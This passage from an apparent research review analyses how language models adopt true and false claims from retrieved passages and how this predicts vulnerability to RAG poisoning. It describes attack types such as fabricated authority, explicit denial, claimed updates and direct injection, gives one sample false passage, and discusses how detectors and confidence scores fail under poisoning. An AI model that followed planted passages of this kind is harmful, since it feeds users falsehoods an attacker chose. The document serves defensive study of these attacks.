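Each change is thus a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The ACU is the average of the three changes, after reversing the sign for the two labels that the evidence does not favour. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose evidence refutes a claim, and the model's probability for "false" rises from 20% to 60%, while "true" falls from 60% to 30% and "undecided" from 20% to 10%. As shares, the changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ACU is 0.5. A negative score means that the model moved away from the conclusion that the evidence supports, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

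On both artificial datasets, the models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, which often produced repulsion. On DRUID, repulsion was rare and supporting evidence had less effect than on the artificial datasets. A researcher with only the artificial results would have overestimated both the effect of supporting text on the models and their resistance to refuting text.

Passages in DRUID also contradicted the model's memory less often. For Llama, 58% of DRUID's supporting passages did so, compared with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA. These gaps are only a rough guide because the passages are different kinds of evidence.

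The repulsion on ConflictQA is surprising because Xie and colleagues found models very receptive to the contrary passages in that collection. The two studies tested different models, and one asked for an answer while the other asked for a verdict on a claim. Hagström and colleagues report that recasting questions as claims did not affect their analysis, so the choice of models is a likelier explanation. Llama 2 7B wrote the ConflictQA claims, which may have made a related model unusually likely to adopt them.

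DRUID also weakens the case for a simple list of persuasive features. An extract's effect on the models correlated little with how closely it matched the claim or whether it referred to outside sources. The finding on outside sources agrees with Wan and colleagues, but the finding on similarity suggests that relevance predicts an extract's effect less well when a search engine has already selected all the extracts. The source mattered more, since refuting extracts from fact-checking sites moved both models more than other refuting extracts did.

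Llama followed the evidence more closely than Pythia on average in all three datasets. The two models therefore kept their order when the passages changed from templates to search results, which favours the opposing view. But two models are too few to show whether a ranking of more models would also hold.

### What the prompt asks for

In the studies so far, the model mostly has to answer from the passage it has read. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. They used questions with two defensible answers, found which one each of six models gave, and then supplied a passage that agreed with or contradicted that answer. The plausible contradictions came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o produced the implausible ones by rewriting passages to clash with common knowledge or logic.

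In one task, the prompt told the model to use only the passage, and in another, to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B followed these instructions. The correct answer is the passage's in the middle column and the model's own in the right-hand column.

| Passage | Correct when told to use only the passage | Correct when told to ignore the passage |
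|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 87% | 77% |
| Plausible contradiction | 70% | 26% |
| Plausible contradiction with an explanation | 86% | 4% |
| Implausible contradiction | 42% | 48% |

A plausible contradiction kept the model from fully adopting the passage when told to adopt it, and from fully ignoring it when told to ignore it. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right helped the model adopt the passage but made it much worse at ignoring it. GPT-5.2, by far the newest model in any of these studies, showed a similar weakness. When told to ignore the passage, it gave its own answer 89% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 34% if the passage plausibly contradicted it and 72% if the contradiction was implausible.

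Weak instructions do not seem to explain why models fail to ignore passages. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B with instructions of three strengths, and plausible contradictions hurt performance most each time. The main experiment also found that models told to use only the passage did worse on contradictory passages than on agreeing ones, but this result is less secure because Mistral did better on the contradictory ones in the repeat test.

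If a single disposition governed both tasks, the models best at following passages when told to would also be the worst at ignoring them. Across the five open models, the rank correlation between success on the two tasks with plausible contradictions, calculated from the published scores, is −0.3. The correlation is negative, as a single disposition would imply, but it is weak, and results from five models that differ greatly in general ability don't show much more.

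In a third task, which is closer to RAG, the model read one passage on each side and had to report both answers. All six models scored 2 to 13 points higher when the contradictory passage was implausible, so models did not simply leave out a false passage when it was less believable. String matching would count an answer that reports both sides as a success for the attacker.

When a language model scores the answers, its own memory can also conflict with the text. GPT-4o marked one answer wrong because it contained dangerous dental advice, although the answer faithfully repeated the passage and the judge was instructed to ignore factual truth. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Such a judge may undercount adoption of the claims that conflict most with its memory.

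### Do attacks resemble artificial tests?

DRUID shows that artificial passages are a poor model of ordinary retrieval, but their artificiality might make them a more realistic test of poisoning attacks. An attacker wants a passage that takes a clear stance, addresses the target question and contradicts the right answer. These features distinguish ConflictQA's passages from search results. Language models also write many planted passages, including those in the PoisonedRAG attack of Zou and colleagues.

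Xie and colleagues' procedure supports this reply. They chose an answer that contradicted the model's belief and had ChatGPT invent evidence for it. They describe many of the resulting passages as disinformation that easily deceives models. In a pilot with 1,000 cases, models were as receptive to passages from ChatGPT as to those from GPT-4. If that holds more widely, a tester would not need to know which model an attacker will use.

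The reply applies only to some tests and some attacks. The same models looked much more resistant when tested with name-swapped passages, which are also artificial, than with passages written by ChatGPT. Some attackers may also lightly edit a genuine document, as Pan, Kan and colleagues did with Wikipedia, rather than have a model write a new one. An adoption rate measured on model-written passages might then be a poor predictor of a model's vulnerability.

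Six models appear in both the PoisonedRAG experiments and those of Xie and colleagues, which allows a rough check. The set-ups are similar, since false text fills nearly all of the context in PoisonedRAG and contrary text fills all of it in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Models with a higher memorization ratio should therefore have a lower attack success rate, giving a negative correlation. The rank correlations, calculated from the published figures for two contrary PopQA passages, are instead positive, at 0.58 on Natural Questions, 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on MS-MARCO. This gives no support to the idea that a close match in passages is enough to predict a ranking, but it does not refute the reply, because there are only six models, possibly in different versions, and the attack nearly always works.

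Another difference is the surrounding text. A weaker attack puts one planted passage among ordinary search results, many of which may be irrelevant to the question. When Xie and colleagues added three irrelevant passages to one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B gave an answer from the irrelevant text 13% of the time and ChatGPT 1%. Such an answer is wrong, but it is not the one the attacker planted. A test without irrelevant passages would not show this difference between the models.

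Researchers could test whether the resemblance is real by measuring planted passages on the features that Hagström and colleagues used, such as length, hedging and overlap with the claim. If the planted passages were closer to DRUID than to ConflictQA, the reply would lose its main premise.

A stronger test would measure adoption in the same models with name-swapped passages, model-written passages and false pages from the open web, then compare how well each rate predicts the models' vulnerability to a poisoning attack. Researchers could also vary how they present the evidence, as *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) does with direct, repeated, paraphrased and indirect statements. If the reply is right, adoption of model-written passages will be the best predictor. If adoption of false web pages predicted vulnerability as well or better, the reply would be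 wrong. If none of the rates predicted it, the choice of passages would not explain the failure.

Even if the reply is right, artificial tests would be realistic only for false adoption, because useful adoption depends on how a model handles the long, hedged and often inconclusive pages that search engines return. A developer who wanted to measure both rates would need to test false adoption with model-written falsehoods and useful adoption with ordinary search results.

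## The view that what matters is telling good passages from bad

A third view is that models differ mainly in how well they tell true passages from false ones. A model that did this well would follow nearly every true passage and reject most false ones, so it would benefit from retrieval while resisting poison. Testing this view requires measuring how often models follow true passages as well as false ones, using the same models and the same prompt, because a model that ignored every passage would also score well on false passages alone.

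### ClashEval and its six models

*ClashEval* measured both rates with 1,294 questions on drug dosages, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places. The researchers asked each model every question without a passage, then with a passage that contained the right answer, and then with versions of that passage altered to give a wrong answer. The errors ranged from slight to absurd. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors of 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed a name such as Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

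The table covers conflicts in which either the passage or the model's closed-book answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Useful adoption | False adoption | Kept its correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
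| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often. Across all six models, the rank correlation between useful and false adoption is −0.31, whereas a single general readiness to follow passages would make the two rise together. Six models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but the gap in false adoption between GPT-4o and Opus is far larger than the margin of error. The models date from 2024, so their rates are now of historical interest, but the comparison still shows that false adoption can differ widely between models with the same useful adoption.

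The paper's text gives Opus a "context bias" of 15.7%, half the 31.3% in the table. The two figures seem to have different denominators. If the passage is wrong in 50 of 100 conflicts and Opus adopts the false answer in about 16, that is 31% of the cases with a wrong passage but 16% of all conflicts. The same halving appears for all six models, and Opus's published accuracy of 74.3% is the average of its 90.1% and 58.5%, as it would be with equal numbers of each kind of conflict. The 31.3% figure is the one to compare with an attack success rate, because every passage the attacker plants is false.

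### Two reasons for a high false adoption rate

A model may adopt many falsehoods because it defers to almost any passage, or because it is bad at telling true passages from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, has a separate measure for each. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

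discrimination = z(useful adoption) − z(false adoption)

readiness = [z(useful adoption) + z(false adoption)] / 2

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) applies these measures, with the sign of the second reversed, to models under pressure from users. Ministral 3 3B, a small model, had a general warning in its prompt. It yielded to 26% of false challenges and 48% of true ones when users worded them neutrally, and to 74% and 84% when users persisted. Persistence thus made the model yield more whether users were right or wrong. Its readiness rose from −0.35 to 0.82, while the drop in its discrimination, from 0.59 to 0.36, was within the margin of error.

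The same formulas give these values for the *ClashEval* models.

| Model | Discrimination | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.77 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o and Gemini were about equally good at telling good passages from bad, so GPT-4o followed false passages more often mostly because it was more ready to follow passages in general. Llama-3 was about as ready to follow passages as Opus but much worse at telling good ones from bad. Its score is less certain than the others because 26% of its answers to false passages matched neither source.

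The distinction matters for forecasting the effects of a deliberate change to a model. A change that only makes the model less ready to follow passages will lead it to follow fewer false passages but also fewer useful ones, while improving its ability to tell good passages from bad can reduce how often it follows false ones without that loss.

A high discrimination score does not prove that a model judges passages on their merits. Useful adoption is measured on questions the model got wrong unaided, and false adoption on questions it got right. A model that ignored a passage's merits and deferred to it whenever it was unsure of its own answer would also have a higher useful rate than false rate. Such a model would be good at recognizing when its own answers are right, which protects it from false passages only on familiar subjects.

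### Implausible claims and confident answers

*ClashEval* provides evidence that whether a model adopts a passage's claim depends on both the passage and the model's confidence. Models adopted claims less often the further they were from the right answer. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg from an altered passage but not 300 mg. The models that did best on the benchmark adopted false claims less often when the errors were small, and their adoption rates fell faster as the errors grew. For errors of the same size, Opus followed false passages about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

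The ability to tell good passages from bad gives only limited protection against poisoning, because an attacker can choose a plausible falsehood. In tests by Sun and colleagues, models had the most trouble ignoring falsehoods of this kind. A false adoption rate averaged over slight and absurd errors therefore probably underestimates how often a model would adopt a carefully chosen lie.

The researchers measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the words of its closed-book answer. In the three models with available probabilities, higher confidence went with lower adoption in all six domains. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45, so adoption was 1 to 4.5 points lower for every 10 points of added confidence. Even at the steepest slope, adoption would be only 45 points lower at complete confidence than at none.

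The models' probabilities contained information that their final answers did not reflect. The researchers ranked the probability of each closed-book answer among all closed-book answers, ranked the probability of each answer given after reading a passage among all answers of that kind, and kept whichever of the two answers ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. On the denominator used in the table, its false adoption fell from 61% to 21%, while the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 4% to 17%. Switching to closed-book answers at random, with the rate of wrongly kept answers held the same, gave only 57.5% accuracy.

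### How average accuracy hides a targeted weakness

Whether it pays to follow passages depends on how often they are wrong. Let w be the share of conflicts in which the passage is wrong, U the useful adoption rate and P the rate at which the model keeps a correct closed-book answer. Then

accuracy = (1 − w)·U + w·P

A reader that followed every passage without ever misreading one would have U = 1 and P = 0, so its accuracy would be 1 − w. It would beat a given model for as long as

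w < (1 − U) / (1 − U + P)

The threshold is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.585), or about 0.14, for Opus and about 0.23 for GPT-4o. If fewer than one conflict in seven involved a wrong passage, a model that always followed the passage would beat Opus, the most discriminating model in the test. Part of this advantage comes from assuming that the follower never misreads a passage. When the passage was right, 5.7% of Opus's answers matched neither source. A follower that made the same mistakes would beat Opus only while w was below about 0.07.

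| Reader | Accuracy at w = 1% | Accuracy at w = 50% | Accuracy at w = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every passage perfectly | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 89.8% | 74.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 61.5% | 32.7% |

*ClashEval* deliberately contains far more errors than an ordinary collection, and it warns against treating its rates as typical of normal use. With real, factual documents, following the text is mostly right. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that five models readily corrected their answers from such documents, but were less likely to do so when the document also happened to mention their original wrong answer.

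The value of w also depends on how much the model knows. Let e be the share of passages that are wrong and m the model's closed-book accuracy. If passages are no more likely to be wrong on subjects the model knows, then

w = e·m / [e·m + (1 − e)(1 − m)]

GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the *ClashEval* questions correctly without a passage. If 5% of passages were wrong, w, the share of conflicts in which the passage is wrong, would be about 4%. A model that knew 90% of the answers would run into fewer conflicts with the same passages, but w would be 32%. Always trusting the passage therefore becomes a worse policy as models learn more.

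An attacker chooses a question and writes a false passage for it, so w is close to 1 on the targeted questions, however reliable the rest of the collection is. Suppose planted passages cause 1% of a system's conflicts and all the other passages are right. A developer comparing average accuracy would see almost no difference between Opus and GPT-4o. But on targeted questions that both models could already answer, Opus would keep the right answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%.

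Measurements from a second *ClashEval* experiment show the same problem. The researchers gave Opus and GPT-4o four more documents alongside the original or altered one. GPT-4o's false adoption fell from 58% to 38%, and its useful adoption barely changed. Opus's false adoption fell from 29% to 24%, but its useful adoption dropped from 90% to 78%. With equal numbers of each kind of conflict, both models would be right about 70% of the time, whereas Opus had led by 13 points with a single document. Opus still adopted fewer falsehoods, and accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

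Low false adoption seems to go with resistance to poisoning in one case. The two Claude models had the lowest false adoption rates in *ClashEval*, and Claude was much more resistant than the other models tested in the 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks. This agreement is encouraging, but it mostly concerns one developer's models, and the two studies may have tested different versions.

### Situated faithfulness

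Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, proposed a score that rewards a model for being right whatever the passage claims. They call this situated faithfulness. The test presents every question twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one, and the score is the average of the two accuracies:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2

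The test has no closed-book filter, so it includes questions the model cannot answer unaided. A false passage does not help with those, so the highest possible score is the average of 100% and the model's closed-book accuracy. A model that follows every passage perfectly scores 50%, and one that ignores every passage scores its closed-book accuracy.

Huang and colleagues tested three models on six sets of questions, using passages of which half were false. When they simply added the passage to the prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.9%, just above what it would have scored by always trusting the passage. It was right 93% of the time with true passages and 15% of the time with false ones. Without passages, it scored 70.8%, so it would have done better on this test by ignoring them all.

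For one of the question sets, the researchers searched Reddit posts for factual errors, turned them into multiple-choice questions and had human annotators check them. GPT-4o answered 84% of these questions correctly on its own and 12.5% after reading the mistaken post. The synthetic passages written for most of the other sets lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the models' weakness is not just a product of machine-written test passages.

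The models did much better when the prompt warned them that the passage might be wrong. The table gives averages over the six question sets.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | True passage, no warning | True passage, warning | False passage, no warning | False passage, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 93% | 92% | 10% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47% | 92% | 86% | 10% | 25% |

For GPT-4o mini, accuracy with false passages rose by 36 points, while accuracy with true ones fell by less than 2. This is strong evidence that a model can become more sceptical of false passages without also rejecting true ones. The warning may not be the only cause, because the researchers also moved the passage to after the question, which makes models rely more on their own knowledge.

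The result also shows that a simple adoption test without a warning can mislead about how models will compare in a system that includes one. The two models seemed equally ready to follow false passages without the warning, but GPT-4o mini was far more resistant with it, partly because it could already answer more of the questions correctly.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models that answered from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. When the supplied facts were wrong, answers scored an average of 0.231 out of 1 with a permissive instruction and 0.005 with a strict one. When the facts were right, the permissive instruction did no worse (0.627 against 0.579). Even so, the models rarely recovered from wrong facts.

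Llama-3-8B sometimes failed to use relevant knowledge it had. One question was which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, and the false passage gave Philadelphia as the answer. The model recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 and noted that it had no information about him in any other city, but it chose Philadelphia because the passage was so detailed.

### Evidence that models discriminate poorly

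If models could recognise misleading passages, they should be able to decline to answer from them. Setiawan tested this in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), using three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In another, four passages did not contain the answer, and the fifth was a genuine passage in which Setiawan had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Setiawan prompted the models to abstain if the context did not contain enough information.

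The models attempted at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing, but 42% on average when given the misleading passage. The highest rate was 74%, for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient reduced the average only to 38%.

Setiawan also sorted all 2,350 answers given to misleading passages under five procedures. The planted answer made up 59.6% of them, other wrong answers 36.2% and right answers 4.3%. These percentages exclude abstentions. An attack success rate would be calculated over all 7,980 trials, about 18% of which produced the planted answer.

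The 4.3% is weaker evidence against the models' judgement than it looks, because their closed-book accuracy on these questions was only 12.0%. A model that does not know who sang a song has little reason to doubt a fluent passage that names the wrong singer. The prompt also asked whether the context was sufficient, and a misleading passage does supply an answer. The study therefore shows that small models rarely abstain just because a passage is false, but it provides much less evidence about whether a well-informed model can reject a passage that contradicts what it knows.

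Checking the passages against the model's own memory helped, but it also lost many correct answers. In one procedure, the model abstained if its answer from the passages conflicted with a reasonably confident closed-book answer. It then answered only 13% of the misleading questions. But it also abstained on half of the questions it had answered correctly from good passages, because when the two answers conflicted, its memory was often wrong.

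The models were more cautious on HotpotQA, where they abstained from 82% of misleading questions, than on Natural Questions, where they abstained from 52%. Setiawan suggests that a changed name often breaks the chain of facts behind a HotpotQA question, so the passage no longer fits. If so, the models were detecting an inconsistency in the text, which an attacker could avoid by writing a consistent passage.

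Better-informed models sometimes fail in a different way, by not acting on what they can recognise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models in three professional domains, with over a million trials. The models reliably identified fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some flagged the fabrication in their reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. Combining sources is close to what a RAG system does when it produces one answer from several passages.

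*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found a similar gap with false statements in users' requests. Eight models, six of them frontier systems, could correct an error when asked about it directly, but failed to correct it in 19% to 90% of cases when it was part of a routine task. One model that corrected 99% of the isolated errors still left 31% uncorrected in a task. A model's closed-book knowledge therefore does not reliably predict whether it will object to a falsehood. However, these errors came from users, and models may treat a retrieved passage differently.

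These results are compatible with the third view, but they make it harder to apply. A tester who shows a model one passage and asks whether it is true may measure an ability the model does not use when it answers questions. Testers have to measure adoption rates on the task the system will perform.

### Confidence rises after a false passage

A system could hold back doubtful answers if models were less confident when misled. This works to some extent when retrieval simply fails to find anything helpful. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that accuracy fell and the models' confidence became more spread out when every passage was unhelpful, while a single helpful passage was enough to raise accuracy and make confidence more concentrated.

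Poisoned passages affect a model's confidence in much the same way as helpful ones. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced two of the five passages given to Llama-3.1-8B with PoisonedRAG texts. The model assigned a higher average probability to the tokens in its poisoned answers than to those in its clean ones. Across ten sampled answers to the same question, the poisoned answers were also more alike. A system that judged answers by either measure would have trusted the poisoned ones more.

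*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* also reports inflated confidence in GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1, even when only about a third of the context was misleading. But confidence fell in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), where a model rated its confidence in its answers from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 95% of its answers from a clean collection and 75% of its answers from a poisoned one, which was still too high for the ratings to be a useful warning.

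The same study tested a separate program that checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The score measures how well the program's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without a defence that filtered the retrieved text, the score was 0.21. The program was usually more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, as one would expect, since the planted text did support the wrong answers.

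A confidence score that is reliable on clean data can fail under attack. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, in models that choose an action without reasoning first. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. The models' calibration error was below 4% on clean inputs and between 7% and 53% on poisoned ones. Requiring higher confidence before accepting an action led to more rejections but did not reliably remove the errors on poisoned inputs.

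A model's confidence before it reads the passage predicts which questions are open to attack better than its confidence afterward, though it doesn't help when the model had no firm answer to begin with. Huang and colleagues compared two simple rules. One kept the closed-book answer if the model was confident enough in it, and the other took the passage's answer if the model was confident enough in that. GPT-4o's situated faithfulness was 74.3% with the first rule and 62.1% with the second. The first rule also did better for the other two models. This fits the *ClashEval* finding that nearly all answers given with a passage had high probabilities, while closed-book probabilities varied widely.

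### What a model's activations reveal

Defenders of the third view can reply that a model's internal computation may contain information about a passage that its output doesn't show. A model computes its answer through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the activations differ when the model is about to give a poisoned answer.

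They ran known poisoning attacks on five models of up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt. They then trained a small neural network to place activations from poisoned answers near one another and away from those of correct answers. The detector gives each new answer the label of the most similar labelled example.

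The detector caught at least 97% of the poisoned answers on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7% of the correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, and with planted texts from three attack methods. Confidence scores, by contrast, can be higher for poisoned answers than for correct ones.

It is less clear whether the activations show that the model recognised a falsehood. Tan and colleagues compared correct answers from clean passages with successful attacks, so the two groups differed in text as well as truth, and the detector may have picked up on the style of planted passages. In one of their own comparisons, a separate language model given only the retrieved text caught 95% to 98% of the poisoned cases and wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of the clean ones, so much of the signal may be in the passages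 themselves. A fairer test would have the same writer produce true and false passages in the same style, and check whether the activations still separated them.

The high detection rates may also depend on the test. Ren and colleagues tried RevPRAG on three sets of questions that require several facts, and included attacks that had failed. They measured how often a detector rated a random poisoned case as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%, and RevPRAG scored only 71% to 75%. Their own detector, which measures how strongly the model's attention concentrates on particular passages, scored 83% to 93%. It still worked when the attack failed, which suggests that it detects a planted passage's influence on the model's attention even when the answer does not change. It may be less reliable on simple questions, where attention could reasonably concentrate on one passage.

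Asking a model directly whether its context was poisoned gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% to 85% by the same measure, but Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing. Size and general ability don't seem to guarantee that a model can identify a planted passage when asked.

A defender who uses activations needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples of poisoned answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to a published detector, but they did not test this. If a detector still worked against such attackers, a system could block poisoned answers without changing the model's adoption rate. The adoption rate would then overstate how many planted answers reach the user.

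## Do models that follow plain false statements also fall to other attacks?

No published study seems to have correlated counterfactual adoption with attack success across the same models. The nearest data come from Zhurekbay and colleagues, who ran five poisoning attacks on eight models. One attack states a wrong answer plainly, much as a counterfactual passage does. If the models that fall to it also fall to the other four, a simple conflict test might be enough to rank models by risk.

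### Five attacks on eight models

Each attack plants one passage per question, and the retriever gives the model five texts. The attacks differ in how the planted passage supports the wrong answer.

- Plain assertion, a one-passage version of PoisonedRAG, presents the wrong answer as fact and does not mention the right one.
- Fabricated authority (an attack called AuthChain) credits the wrong answer to invented experts or institutions.
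- Explicit denial (DenialRAG, the researchers' own attack) names the right answer and gives a reason to reject it.
- Claimed update (CorruptRAG) presents the right answer as outdated and the wrong one as newly confirmed.
- Direct injection (PIA-direct) is closer to a command. The researchers call it "assertive" in one place and "instruction-style" in another, so it may combine a claim with an instruction.

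One question was how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, but the denial passage gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to lists that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets and kept only questions that the system answered correctly from a clean collection. Models should therefore rarely give the target answer without a planted passage, so that rate, b in the ASR formula, should be close to zero. They scored answers by string matching. The table gives each model's ASR averaged over the three datasets.

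| Model | Plain assertion | Fabricated authority | Explicit denial | Claimed update | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 90% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 85% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 74% | 77% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
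| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 40% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 52% | 46% | 45% |

These attacks fail often enough to separate the models, which the original five-passage PoisonedRAG attack did not.

### How well plain assertion ranks the models

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n models, with d the gap between a model's two ranks,

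ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here is the calculation for plain assertion and fabricated authority on Natural Questions. Rank 1 is the most vulnerable model, and tied models share a rank.

| Model | Plain assertion | Rank | Fabricated authority | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 1 | 87% | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 2 | 83% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 3 | 60% | 5 | 4 |
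| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4 | 65% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 5.5 | 73% | 3 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 5.5 | 48% | 7 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 7 | 38% | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 8 | 51% | 6 | 4 |

The squared gaps add up to 17.5, so ρ = 1 − 105/504 = 0.79. The next table gives the correlation between plain assertion and each of the other attacks. Its last three columns leave out Mistral-7B. These figures were calculated for this report from the published scores, not by Zhurekbay and colleagues.

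| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions, no Mistral | HotpotQA, no Mistral | MS-MARCO, no Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Explicit denial | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Claimed update | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Direct injection | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

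Across all eight models, a model's rank on plain assertion predicts its rank well for fabricated authority and explicit denial, less well for claimed updates, and poorly for direct injection. With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. All six correlations for authority and denial exceed that, one of the three for updates only just reaches it, and none for injection comes close. The three datasets share the same eight models, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

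The models rank almost identically under fabricated authority and explicit denial, with correlations of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93, partly because DenialRAG builds on AuthChain's general design. The two high rows in the table are therefore closer to one finding than to two.

### How much depends on one model

Mistral-7B is the model most vulnerable to plain assertion on all three datasets, but only the sixth or seventh most vulnerable to direct injection. Without it, the correlations between vulnerability to plain assertion and to injection roughly double, to between 0.60 and 0.76, and on HotpotQA injection becomes the attack that plain assertion predicts best. There is no good reason to exclude Mistral, and choosing which model to drop after seeing the results would make for a poor test. Still, the evidence that plain assertion fails to predict injection comes mostly from this one model, so that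 conclusion is not secure. The evidence that plain assertion predicts vulnerability to persuasive false claims is fairly good.

It is not clear why Mistral resists injection. Small size alone doesn't seem to make a model bad at carrying out commands embedded in a passage, since LLaMA-3.1-8B is about the same size as Mistral and gave the target answer in 84% to 92% of injection cases.

Sampling noise is another limit. Six of the eight models scored between 46% and 56% against plain assertion on Natural Questions, and a score near 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of those six could easily change with different questions. Five of the eight models also come from OpenAI, and none comes from Anthropic or Google.

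Each score also depends on how often the retriever finds the planted passages. This should have little effect on how the models rank within one attack, because all eight use the same retriever. It matters more for comparisons between attacks, since the retriever may find plain passages less often than update passages. Injection scored 99% against GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA, so the retriever found nearly all of the injection passages. The highest score for plain assertion on HotpotQA is 73%, so the retriever could have found between about 73% and 100% of the plain passages.

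### Is plain assertion a fair stand-in for a conflict test?

A typical conflict test supplies only the false passage, while these attacks put it among four others. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured the effect of adding clean passages for two of the models, using the denial passages on Natural Questions. With the planted passage alone, the ASR was 87% for Mistral-7B and 86% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. With four clean passages beside it, the ASR was 89% and 88%, and with nineteen it was 93% and 83%. For these two small models, a test with a single passage would have predicted the ASR of the full system to within a few points.

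The same may not be true of newer models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a single sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 questions about people, films, books and similar subjects. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.4% of the time, but in the poisoning experiments, plain assertion had an ASR of only 46%, 46% and 30% against it.

GPT-5.5 is the only model that clearly appears in both studies, and the gap between its results has several possible causes. The poisoned system also supplied other passages, and the retriever may sometimes have missed the planted one. The questions also differ, since Jeripity Venkata included obscure subjects on which a model may have had no prior answer, while the poisoning study kept only questions that the system had answered correctly from clean text. Measuring GPT-5.5's ASR on the same questions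 with only the plain passage would show how much the surrounding passages contribute.

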